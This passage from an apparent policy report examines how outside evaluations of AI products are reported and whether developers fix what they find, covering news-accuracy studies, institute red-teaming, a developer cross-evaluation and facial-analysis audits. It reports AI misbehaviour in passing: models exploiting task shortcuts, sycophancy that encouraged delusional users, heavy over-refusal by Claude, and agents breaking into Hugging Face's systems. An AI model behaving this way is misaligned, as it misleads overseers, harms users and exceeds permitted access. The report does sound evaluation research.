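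The products had changed between the rounds, as the next table shows.

| Assistant | First round, December 2024 | Second round, May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Enterprise version, GPT-4o | Free version, GPT-4o |
| Copilot | Pro version, model not specified | Free version, default model |
| Gemini | Standard version, model not specified | Free version, 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity | Pro version, default model | Free version, default model |

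The BBC moved from paid to free versions of at least three assistants, which makes it harder to say how much any one product improved. The organisers also had to settle the questions further in advance because they were coordinating so many broadcasters, and fewer questions were about stories that were still developing when the assistants answered. Assistants are known to struggle with such stories, so part of the improvement may be due to easier questions.

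Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the first study caused it. The BBC published that study in February 2025, less than four months before it collected the new answers, and the developers were updating their products anyway. None of them is on record as having changed anything because of the BBC's findings. There was also no comparison group, such as an assistant the BBC hadn't criticised, to show what would have happened without the study. BBC/EBU claim only that the comparison gives a sense of the direction the assistants are moving in, which seems right.

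### The broadcasters' own interests

The journalists' employers have a stake in the result. People who get their news from an assistant may stop visiting a broadcaster's website, and some of the broadcasters are in dispute with the companies they tested. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025 over its use of BBC reporting, according to City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources*. The study also recommends more control for publishers over their content and more prominent links to it, which would benefit the broadcasters directly.

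The organisers can reply that the journalists didn't know which assistant they were marking, that project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, and that an assistant lost no marks for using another publisher's reporting. The BBC and EBU also published dozens of the answers and explained the fault in each, so readers can judge many of the examples themselves.

These precautions protect the individual marks better than they protect the choice of criteria. The question on editorialising, for example, covered only opinions that readers might attribute to the journalist's own employer. Some of the published examples also reflect a very strict standard. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive", because readers might think the judgement came from NOS. A broadcaster with a duty of impartiality has good reason to care about this, but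 many users probably wouldn't notice. The factual errors, such as those about who was pope, are much less open to the objection, because people can check them without trusting the BBC's motives.

All the participants were public broadcasters with similar editorial standards, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 22 more varied organizations would be. A consumer group or a university could have re-marked a sample at little cost. The BBC seemed to see the value of an outside judge. Tobitt reports that, after the first study, it called for a regulator or research institute to regularly evaluate the accuracy of news on AI platforms.

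### Whether the marking was blind

BBC/EBU say that the assistants were anonymous, and DW confirms that its reviewers didn't know which one had written an answer. This should have limited any bias against products the journalists disliked. The blinding was probably imperfect, because Gemini had a distinctive habit of crediting broadcasters without a link. But each journalist marked only about 11 answers on average, which left little opportunity to learn the assistants' styles.

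A bigger weakness is that the journalists knew every answer came from an AI. The organisers didn't mix in any answers written by people, so we don't know how often journalists would find a significant issue in, say, a newspaper's explainer on the same subject. BBC/EBU accept that all media organisations occasionally make errors of these types, and argue that news organisations have procedures for correcting them, but they didn't measure how often the errors occur. The assistants' 45% would look much worse if journalists applying the same rules found significant issues in 5% of human work than if they found them in 30%.

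### Whether the questions match real use

The choice of questions is fairly defensible. They came from real searches, and nobody chose them to trip the assistants up. BBC/EBU add that the questions broadly match three of the five main uses of AI for news in a later Reuters Institute survey. Few concerned breaking news, so the study may even have made the assistants look better than they are.

The request in front of each question is harder to defend as typical use, because few people ask an assistant to rely on one named broadcaster. BBC/EBU included it to see how assistants treat broadcasters' content, and they acknowledge that it may explain why Gemini named the broadcaster without linking to its reporting. Gemini's 72% for sourcing may be higher than the rate its ordinary users saw. The organisers could have measured the effect by repeating a few questions without the request.

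Lifting the blocks on the broadcasters' websites had a similar drawback, because it gave the assistants access to reporting that they normally lack. In *Revealed*, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, describes a small experiment it later ran with 100 news queries. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Perplexity cited it in 36% of its answers, City AM reports. British users of ChatGPT may have been getting answers based on quite different sources from those in the broadcasters' test, though we can't tell whether those answers were better or worse.

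If a group repeats the study to learn how assistants treat a broadcaster's reporting, it makes sense to lift the blocks and ask for that reporting. If the group wants to learn what answers the public normally gets, it should leave the blocks in place and ask the questions as people normally would.

### What the broadcasters asked for

The broadcasters published a toolkit with the study to help developers fix the faults. It has a checklist for a good answer to a news question and a detailed classification of errors. The faults BBC/EBU list include invented links, false statements about which sources are available, refusals to answer legitimate questions and an over-confident tone. Developers could use these categories to write their own tests. The toolkit also covers teaching the public about the limits of AI assistants.

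The study recommended that AI companies reduce errors quickly, publish their own results by language and market, and cite news in an agreed format with prominent links. It also proposed a formal dialogue with them on standards. The EBU urged regulators, at both EU and national level, to use the laws they already have on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information, and it wanted independent monitoring to continue. The EBU and other media groups also set up a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", which, DW reports, calls on AI companies to take more responsibility for how their products handle news.

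Publishing error rates by market would be especially useful because outsiders could then track a product's accuracy between studies. But companies would have to agree on what counts as an error, or each could choose a definition that makes its own product look better.

### What the developers said

The public response was thin. Reuters asked the companies to comment on the findings, but the report carried in Deccan Herald's *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows* cites only things they had said before:

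- Google had said on its website that it welcomed feedback that would help it improve Gemini.
- OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were trying to solve the problem of hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that a model generates.
- Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, which is not the default free search that the broadcasters tested.

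DW also reports OpenAI's statement to the BBC about the first study, in February 2025. OpenAI didn't address the errors and said that ChatGPT helped users discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links and attribution.

There is no documented reply from any of the four developers to the October findings themselves, or any documented change that they attributed to the study. This doesn't prove they ignored it, because the EBU was already in talks with technology companies on behalf of its members, and a developer can fix a fault without announcing it.

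OpenAI could have argued that the results were out of date. By 16 October 2025, six days before the EBU announced the findings, free users of ChatGPT got a basic version of GPT-5 by default instead of GPT-4o. Google had a weaker case for this argument, because Gemini's free version still ran 2.5 Flash.

### Whether anyone repeated the study

When the EBU announced the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, at a side event of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva, it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the October 2025 figures in its report of that appeal. No second international round is documented. Meanwhile, in the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the share of people who use chatbots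 for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year.

The only documented repeat in 2026 is Polish. Markowska (2026) writes in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a readership research organisation, presented a replication in January with results close to those from other countries. This extends the finding to a language the original study didn't cover. But there was no earlier Polish round to compare it with, so it can't show whether any assistant had improved.

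The amount of work the method requires probably helps explain why there has been no second round. Journalists told BBC/EBU that it could take several hours to check a single answer. Even at one hour each, checking the roughly 3,060 answers in the full study would take one person nearly two years. BBC/EBU accept that the method relies too heavily on human reviewers to serve as a regular benchmark.

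Some of the faults take much less work to check. A program can detect whether an answer contains a link, so the broadcasters could put the same 30 questions to Gemini every month and see whether it still omits sources in 42% of answers. Journalists would then need to read only a small sample to check whether the links support the claims.

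## Reporting findings so that a developer can act on them

The broadcasters named the four assistants they tested and listed each one's faults separately, so Google could see that Gemini's main problem was sourcing. Readers of the Network's later reports can't match a fault to a developer. Before anyone knows the results, organisers should decide how much to reveal, whom to tell first and what the developer may change.

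### Naming the systems

In the fraud and leakage strand of the Network's third exercise, Seah and colleagues call the two agents Model A and Model B. They describe A as a larger model whose developer keeps the weights private, and B as a smaller one that anyone can download. Withholding the names suited an exercise that was mainly about methods, but one of the agents passed fewer than a quarter of its tasks on average, and readers can't tell which company should look into that.

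In the multilingual exercise, Vij and colleagues name the two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but label their results only A and B. Their report has a chapter of potential lessons for developers, but neither Mistral nor Google, which makes Gemma, can tell from the labels which results are its own. Either company could find out by running the tests itself, because the Network published the prompts and anyone can download both models. The labels therefore mainly hid which results belonged to which model from readers without the time or equipment to run the tests.

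It can make sense to use letters instead of product names, because a single run marked by a few reviewers is weak evidence for a public accusation, and a developer may cooperate more readily with a study that won't embarrass it. But a group that wants a product to change needs adverse findings, meaning results that show a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. It can publish a study of methods with letters and still send each developer its own results on the same day. If a fault could harm users and a second member has reproduced it, the group should normally name the product publicly too. The group should include this rule in its plan from the start.

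### What a usable finding contains

*Audit Cards* proposes what readers need to know about an evaluation as a whole, and FLARE-AI is a proposed form for reporting individual faults.

*Audit Cards* recommends that evaluators justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. It also recommends that they say whether and when they will repeat the test, and what would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. They should give a contact and a way to request corrections.

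Few reports come close to this. The study scored 20 reports from 2023–2025 on each part of its template, from 0 (missing) to 2 (thorough), and the average was 0.86. The average for information on how the organisers chose and paid the evaluators was only 0.15. The government institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were among the most thorough overall, but both scored zero on this point. The scores measure disclosure and not the quality of the testing, so a report can get full marks for the part on review by stating that nobody reviewed it and explaining why.

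*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems that outsiders can use to report flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and drew on consultations with 49 experts. One OpenAI form has seven fields, while the form used by MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Developers told the researchers that a repair team needs to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product) and where the person was, because laws differ by place. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

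The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first answer yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even as evidence, so the form directs people reporting it to the proper authorities. A group that plans to test image generators should take legal advice on this before it starts.

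FLARE-AI can also send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. An attack on one company's model may work on others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Bodies that jointly evaluate several products can use the form to notify all the developers at once. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. So far, security researchers have only tried prototypes, using flaws they had already found.

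In its 2026 advice to outside evaluators, OpenAI suggests that reports include the checks evaluators made for misleading results. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, at a given level of reliability. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A report should give both numbers and explain the correction, because the developer may disagree about which successes to exclude.

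### Turning a weak finding into a usable one

Suppose several institutes test whether an assistant helps with scam messages, and report that it "often helps fraudsters who write in Kiswahili". The developer can't do much with this because its staff don't know which version of the assistant the institutes used, what they counted as help or how often it happened. The table shows the same finding in a form the staff could act on, with invented figures.

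| Part of the finding | What the institutes report |
|---|---|
| System and version | The free Android app with its version number, the default model, memory off, an ordinary account in Kenya |
| Conditions | 200 requests for scam messages in Kiswahili and the same 200 in English, each in a new chat, during the first week of March |
| Frequency | A usable scam message in 62 Kiswahili chats (31%) and 18 English ones (9%) |
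| Severity | A fraudster needs no special skill or paid account, and about 3 attempts on average in Kiswahili, compared with 11 in English |
| Evidence | All 80 failed chats with their times, and the marks of two reviewers for each language |
| Likely cause | Through the API, without the app's filter, the model complied with 33% of the Kiswahili requests and 20% of the English ones |
| Proposed remedy | Make the filter work as well in Kiswahili as in English, without blocking more genuine bank warnings |
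| Retest | 1 June, with 200 unused requests in each language |

The gap between the two languages is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average number of attempts needed for one success is one divided by the success rate, assuming every attempt has the same chance. Reporting this number follows OpenAI's suggestion that evaluators report the expected cost of each success, because even a low success rate can be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

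In the API comparison, the filter seems to stop more than half of the English scam messages (the rate falls from 20% to 9%) but hardly any of the Kiswahili ones. The model itself is also weaker in Kiswahili, but fixing the filter is probably quicker. If the institutes had tested only the app, the developer might have spent months retraining the model first.

The institutes should also say in advance what result would count as a repair. If the true Kiswahili rate falls to 9%, a test with 200 new requests will usually give a result between 5% and 13%. They could therefore accept the repair if no more than 26 of the 200 requests produce a usable scam. They also need to repeat the harmless requests to check for needless refusals.

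### Whom to tell first

Evaluators should report a fault privately first if publishing it would help an attacker. In the scam example, fraudsters would learn which language to use even from a headline about Kiswahili. If an assistant names the wrong pope, there is no such danger, and publishing the fault immediately lets users be more careful.

Private notice needs a deadline, because otherwise the developer can delay publication by delaying the repair. Thirty days might be reasonable for the Kiswahili filter, with an extension if the developer shows it is making progress. The evaluators should state their publication date in the first message. Longpre and colleagues report that developers and coordinators need to know whether a reporter has published a flaw, or is about to, to decide what to deal with first. But of the organisations whose reporting systems they studied, only Google and CERT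 (a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws) ask for this information.

Organisers also need to leave time for writing and checking the report. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that a quick round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The institute therefore drafts its report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, before it gets access to the model. A joint group could use such a draft to agree on wording before anyone knows which company the results will reflect badly on.

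UK AISI also wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. It has to tell a developer enough to fix a fault without revealing its full methods. One way to do this is to share every failed case from the first test and keep a separate set of tasks for the retest, as in the scam example. UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings relevant to national security.

### One report or several, and the developer's reply

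A single joint report gives the developer one list to work through. But the evaluating bodies must agree on every sentence, and often the easiest way to do that is to leave out whatever one of them objects to. Separate reports avoid this, but a developer that receives several may get conflicting requests or respond only to the mildest report. It seems best to publish one shared list of findings with the evidence, and to let the bodies sign their own conclusions where they disagree about severity or what the developer should do.

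The developer should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to review the draft. It can point out factual errors, supply evidence and write a reply, which the evaluators print in full. The evaluators decide what to correct and publish a list of the changes they made at the developer's request. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluators publish without its reply. The developer may ask them to remove details that would help an attacker, but the finding and its severity should stay in.

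### The US and UK institutes with OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the best-documented cases of developers fixing privately reported flaws date from 2025, when the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. This work built on agreements with both companies that NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, announced in 2024. The US institute planned to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its UK partner.

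OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two separate pieces of work. In one, CAISI, the US institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. If CAISI had reported the flaws after its first look, OpenAI might reasonably have treated them as less urgent.

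UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, from May until GPT-5's release in August. The institute tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tested it again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. It responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to a fix.

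According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. The testers had internal information and tools that real attackers lack, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws would therefore have been much harder for an outsider to find, so a report on severity should state what help the testers had.

The two institutes found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic says it patched some of these and improved its detection of harmful requests. After one finding, it redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking the particular attack. This is a good reason for evaluators to propose what a fix should achieve and leave the method to the developer, since a request for a specific patch might have led to a narrower fix.

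The institutes themselves published very little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the testing with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does much the same. Both institutes support the companies' accounts in general, but the public has no independent list of findings to compare with the repairs. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* later repeated that the testing had led to concrete improvements, but this adds little evidence because it comes from the same company.

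### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic also tried a more public approach. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models through the API, with some external safeguards relaxed. They published separate reports on 27 August. The table summarises Anthropic's findings, from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's findings (OpenAI, 2025).

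| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Good results | o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Claude or better overall | Both were strong at keeping to their instructions when users tried to override them |
| Main concerns | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests; all except o3 were sycophantic to some degree | Both were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks; they refused up to 70% of questions in tests for made-up facts |
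| Improvements claimed by the company tested | GPT-5 was less sycophantic, made up fewer facts and resisted misuse better | Claude Opus 4.1 was much better on misuse and somewhat better on sycophancy; new system prompts should also help |

Sycophancy here means agreeing too much with the user. In its worst form, models gradually began to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional. Anthropic found this in its own models too, especially Opus 4.

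The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI shows why a right of reply is useful. Anthropic's software gave OpenAI's models tool instructions in an unfamiliar plain-text format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all the conversations. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. A developer is well placed to notice such problems in tests of its own model. The two companies shared results with each other before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

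Another weakness is that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score conversations, including some of Opus 4's own. The scoring was nearly always blind, but a model may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Vij and colleagues used a judge from outside the tested models' families to avoid this bias.

The findings were a fairly rough guide for fixing the models. Bowman and colleagues give the models, the conditions and many examples, but they warn that their average scores have no meaning as absolute values, because the scores depend on a somewhat arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. OpenAI could see what kinds of failure to look for, but not how often they would occur in ChatGPT. That frequency was even harder to estimate because safeguards were relaxed and both companies tested models rather than finished products.

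It's also difficult to link the improvements to the exchange. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing, and said Anthropic's concerns broadly matched its existing priorities. Anthropic itself measured the progress of Opus 4.1, and neither company reported a retest by the other. The changes Anthropic listed didn't address Claude's frequent refusals, although OpenAI had recommended giving them specific attention.

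There seems to have been no second round. OpenAI thought more standardised test software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in another company's models. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use might work better on a large scale.

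### Private repair and publication

Private reporting worked well for the ChatGPT Agent flaws. The evaluators demonstrated specific faults, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. A developer may also argue less about a finding that doesn't threaten its reputation. But outsiders can't see which faults a developer chose not to fix, and evaluators may hesitate to push for a fix because they depend on the developer for access.

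Publishing findings lets other people repeat a test and lets users avoid a faulty product, but it is slower than private reporting and gives the developer more reason to dispute the result. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings, more than seven weeks after the start of July, OpenAI could already point to a newer model. Both companies also warned readers against exact comparisons between their models, which limits the pressure the results could put on either.

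Evaluators can get much of the benefit of both private and public reporting by reporting security faults privately and publishing a short record later. The record would list the number of findings at each level of severity, when the developer received each finding and reported it fixed, and whether the evaluators retested the fix. None of this would show an attacker how to get past a safeguard. OpenAI's account contains a few of these figures, but the company chose which ones to give. The evaluators should publish the record themselves, and their agreement with the developer should guarantee their right to do so before testing begins.

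Unfixed flaws are harder to report, because describing one could help an attacker find it. The record can say how many there are and how long each has been open without saying what they are. If three serious flaws are still open after six months, users and governments can at least ask the developer why.

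## Finding out whether developers changed anything

A developer can promise to fix a fault and never do it, or fix it and tell nobody. Anyone judging the effect of a joint evaluation needs to know whether the product or policy changed and, if it did, whether the evaluation caused the change. The cause is much harder to establish, because developers regularly change their products for other reasons.

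### Degrees of uptake

It helps to record how far each finding got, and not just whether the developer "responded".

| Degree | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The developer accepts that the concern is real | OpenAI said that Anthropic's concerns in 2025 broadly matched its own priorities |
| Stated plan | The developer says what it will change, preferably with a date | Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026 |
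| Documented fix | The developer describes a specific change and the finding that led to it | OpenAI described repairing two flaws that the US institute had found in ChatGPT Agent |
| Verified fix | Someone else retests the changed system and finds the fault gone or much rarer | Researchers retested three companies' facial-analysis software in 2018 |
| Changed policy or release decision | The developer changes a rule, or delays or restricts a product, and links this to the finding | OpenAI changed how it enforced some policies after reports from UK AISI |

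An acknowledgement or a plan isn't uptake yet, because nothing has changed, but it is worth recording so that evaluators can later compare it with what the developer did. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November 2026, it linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that it and five other technology companies had signed in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, broader promise. A fair record would show a plan that OpenAI has so far carried out only in part.

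A changed release decision isn't necessarily a better outcome than a verified fix, because a company can postpone a model and then release it with the same fault. Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a developer decides on a release. A finding could go through several of these stages within a few weeks, and the public might see only the finished product.

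The evaluators' record of findings and repairs should also show each degree a finding reached, with the date and who supplied the evidence. Two people should classify developers' responses independently, because their announcements are often vague about what they changed.

### The Belfer Center study

In November 2026, Harvard University's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a large count of developers' responses by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 reports on the most advanced AI systems that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

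The team classified only 211 of these findings (19%) as adverse, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard. They judged the hazard by the developers' own published safety frameworks, so it is hard for a company to complain that the standard was unfair. But everyday faults, such as those the broadcasters found, would probably not count.

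Of the 211 findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team then checked whether each had received a specific and proportionate response. To count, the response had to be a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Acknowledgements and plans didn't count, but retesting the system wasn't required. There was no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). The other 25 (14.0%) had at least a documented fix or a restriction on access.

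The team counted policy responses separately from company responses. They found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. Policy uptake is weaker evidence than a company response that a product changed, because a government could mention a finding in its guidance without any developer acting on it.

The team concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify. This wording seems right. It would be wrong to say that developers ignored 86% of the serious problems outsiders found.

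### What the 86% leaves out

The study counts a fix as no response if the company didn't publish it or didn't attribute it to the evaluators. It therefore can't rule out unreported fixes, and doesn't claim to. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, 102 of the 179 significant findings (57%) would have been fixed, but the published figure would still be 86% without a response.

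Developers probably make some fixes without crediting the outside evaluators who prompted them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes subject-matter experts who try out a model and give structured input to the company's own assessment of it. If OpenAI tightened a safeguard as a result, it might well credit its own assessment. System cards also give little space to outside work, with an average of only about two outside evaluations per card, based on the figures in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*

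Unpublished findings, such as those in UK AISI's private reports to OpenAI in 2025, are also missing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI let outside evaluators of GPT-5 publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but work done before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement and needed the company's approval.

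Leaving out private reports could bias the result in either direction. Private reports may lead to more fixes than public ones because the evaluators and engineers are in regular contact, so leaving them out would make developers look less responsive than they are. But a company that can approve reports may hold back those about faults it hasn't fixed, which would make it look more responsive than it is.

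Some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked, so the share of findings that led to a successful repair could be below 14%. Developers also had less time to respond to newer findings. A finding from August 2026 had been public for less than four months when the study appeared, while one from 2023 had been public for about three years. Anyone repeating the count should report the share of findings that received a response within a fixed period, such as six months, and leave out findings more recent than that.

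The study also can't show whether joint findings prompt changes more often than other findings do. Only a handful of joint evaluations have been done, so they can be at most a small part of the 449 reports. Some, such as the Network's fraud and leakage tests, didn't name the models, so their results wouldn't count as adverse findings under the study's definition.

A useful comparison would need many more joint findings about named systems. If developers documented a fix for 14% of ordinary findings and 28% of joint ones, a study would need about 130 findings of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would also have to match the findings by severity and developer, because joint groups may choose different faults to report or find it easier to work with responsive companies.

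### The facial-analysis audits

Some older research retested a finding and added companies that the first test hadn't named. The first test, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), covered software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies a face as male or female. A joint group could use the same design, although this research wasn't a joint evaluation.

Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, while the highest rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

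The researchers sent the three companies the paper, without company names, in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then retested the three products and tested similar ones from Amazon and Kairos, all on the same day in August 2018. Nobody had given the companies the test photographs in the meantime, so they couldn't have improved their products by training on them. The table shows the share of faces that each product misclassified. Some of the 2018 figures come from subtracting the published improvement from the 2017 rate.

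| Company | Named in the first audit | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | −7.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | −8.3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | −5.7 |
| *Average, named* | | 9.4% | 2.2% | −7.2 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Unknown |
| *Average, unnamed* | | Unknown | 7.6% | Unknown |

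In August 2018, the named companies' average error rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower than the unnamed companies'. The gap was larger for darker-skinned women. Amazon's product misclassified them 31.4% of the time, and Kairos's did so 22.5% of the time.

This gap isn't the effect of naming, because the two groups might have differed from the start. The usual way to allow for that is to compare changes:

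effect of naming = (change at named companies) − (change at unnamed companies)

The named companies' average error fell by 7.2 points. If Amazon and Kairos didn't improve over the same period, the estimated effect of naming is 7.2 points. If their average error fell by 4 points, the effect is only 3.2. Naming would have had no effect if their average error in 2017 was about 14.9%, which is higher than the error of any of the three companies in the first audit. That seems unlikely but possible, and testing all five companies in 2017 would have settled it.

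Five companies is also a very small sample, however many photographs each product classified. If naming made no difference and the researchers had picked the three named companies at random, those companies would still have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten. The researchers actually chose them for reasons such as market share. They picked Kairos for the retest because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, so the audit may have influenced Kairos too, and the comparison may understate the effect.

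Errors fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This difference makes it more plausible that the audit mattered, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the software already made so few errors on lighter-skinned men that it had almost no room to improve.

Amazon's later behaviour is more convincing. Amazon had served as a comparison in the previous round, and the 2019 paper named it. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released an updated product after the audit results came out.

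*Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. Such audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that were tested, so a retest should include some related tasks that weren't in the original report. For example, if a developer has improved its filter for scam messages in Kiswahili, the evaluators should also try Kiswahili requests for other kinds of help with crime, and requests for scam messages in a language they haven't reported on.

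### Planning a comparison before the first test

A group that wants to measure its own effect has to plan for this before the first test, because nobody can now collect the missing results for 2017. The broadcasters' comparison of their two rounds had the same weakness, since the BBC had already criticised every assistant in it.

The simplest improvement is to fix the date of a retest in advance, so that the evaluators can't wait for a result they like. They need the same settings and scoring as before and a set of unused tasks. One retest may miss later changes. In the facial-analysis case, a retest 90 days after the companies received the paper would have caught IBM's new version but missed the other two companies' new versions. A second retest at nine months would have caught those, and could also have shown whether IBM's repair had lasted.

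The group can also compare developers it has publicly named with those it hasn't yet named. It should test all of them at the start, draw lots to decide which half to name first, and name the rest after the retest. If every developer gets its own results privately, the comparison measures the effect of publicity, and each one still learns of its faults. The group shouldn't delay naming a product when users need to know about a danger.

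Most joint evaluations cover only a few products, so this design will rarely give a firm answer unless several evaluations use it and combine their results. If two of four developers are named, those two would improve the most one time in six by chance alone. If five of ten are named, the chance falls to one in 252.

Flaws usually far outnumber developers, so it may be better to compare flaws that the group reports with flaws that it withholds. Suppose the evaluators find 200 minor faults in one assistant, such as missing source links. They report 100 chosen at random and withhold the rest for 90 days. In the retest, the developer has fixed 40 of the reported faults and 15 of the others. An estimated 15 of the reported faults would therefore have been fixed anyway, so the reports account for about 25 of the 40 repairs, with a margin of error of about 12.

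This works only for faults that can safely wait, and the developer should agree to the design without knowing which faults are in which half. It also fails if one repair fixes faults in both halves. For example, if Google changed Gemini to always add links, both reported and unreported faults would disappear, and the reports would seem to have had no effect. The evaluators can reduce this problem by grouping faults by likely cause and randomly assigning each whole group to one half. That leaves fewer independent cases, which widens the margin of error.

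Researchers already create a rough version of this comparison without meaning to. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell just one developer when the flaw affects others too. A joint group could collect the cases where only one developer was told and check whether that developer fixed the flaw sooner than the others. It would have to interpret the result carefully, because researchers may choose the developer they expect to listen, and the others may read about the flaw in a published paper.

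Longpre and Appel also propose a central body that would pass reports on to every affected developer. If developers received those reports at the same time, the comparison between them would no longer be possible, but the body would have a reliable record of when each one learned of a flaw.

### The Hugging Face reports and the order of events

A developer can learn of a problem well before a report on it is published. On 18 August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) covers the reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published eight days later, on 26 August.

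OpenAI's pause was a major change, but it is unclear whether the outside investigation led to it. OpenAI announced the pause eight days before the reports came out, so their publication can't have caused it. The investigation itself might have, because the METR and Redwood staff who worked at OpenAI may have shared early conclusions. It is also quite possible that OpenAI would have paused without them, since it knew about the incident from its own work.

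A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake by counting only changes made after publication, which misses any fix a developer made earlier in response to a private warning. Evaluators can help researchers avoid both mistakes by publishing when they first contacted the developer and when they first shared each main finding.

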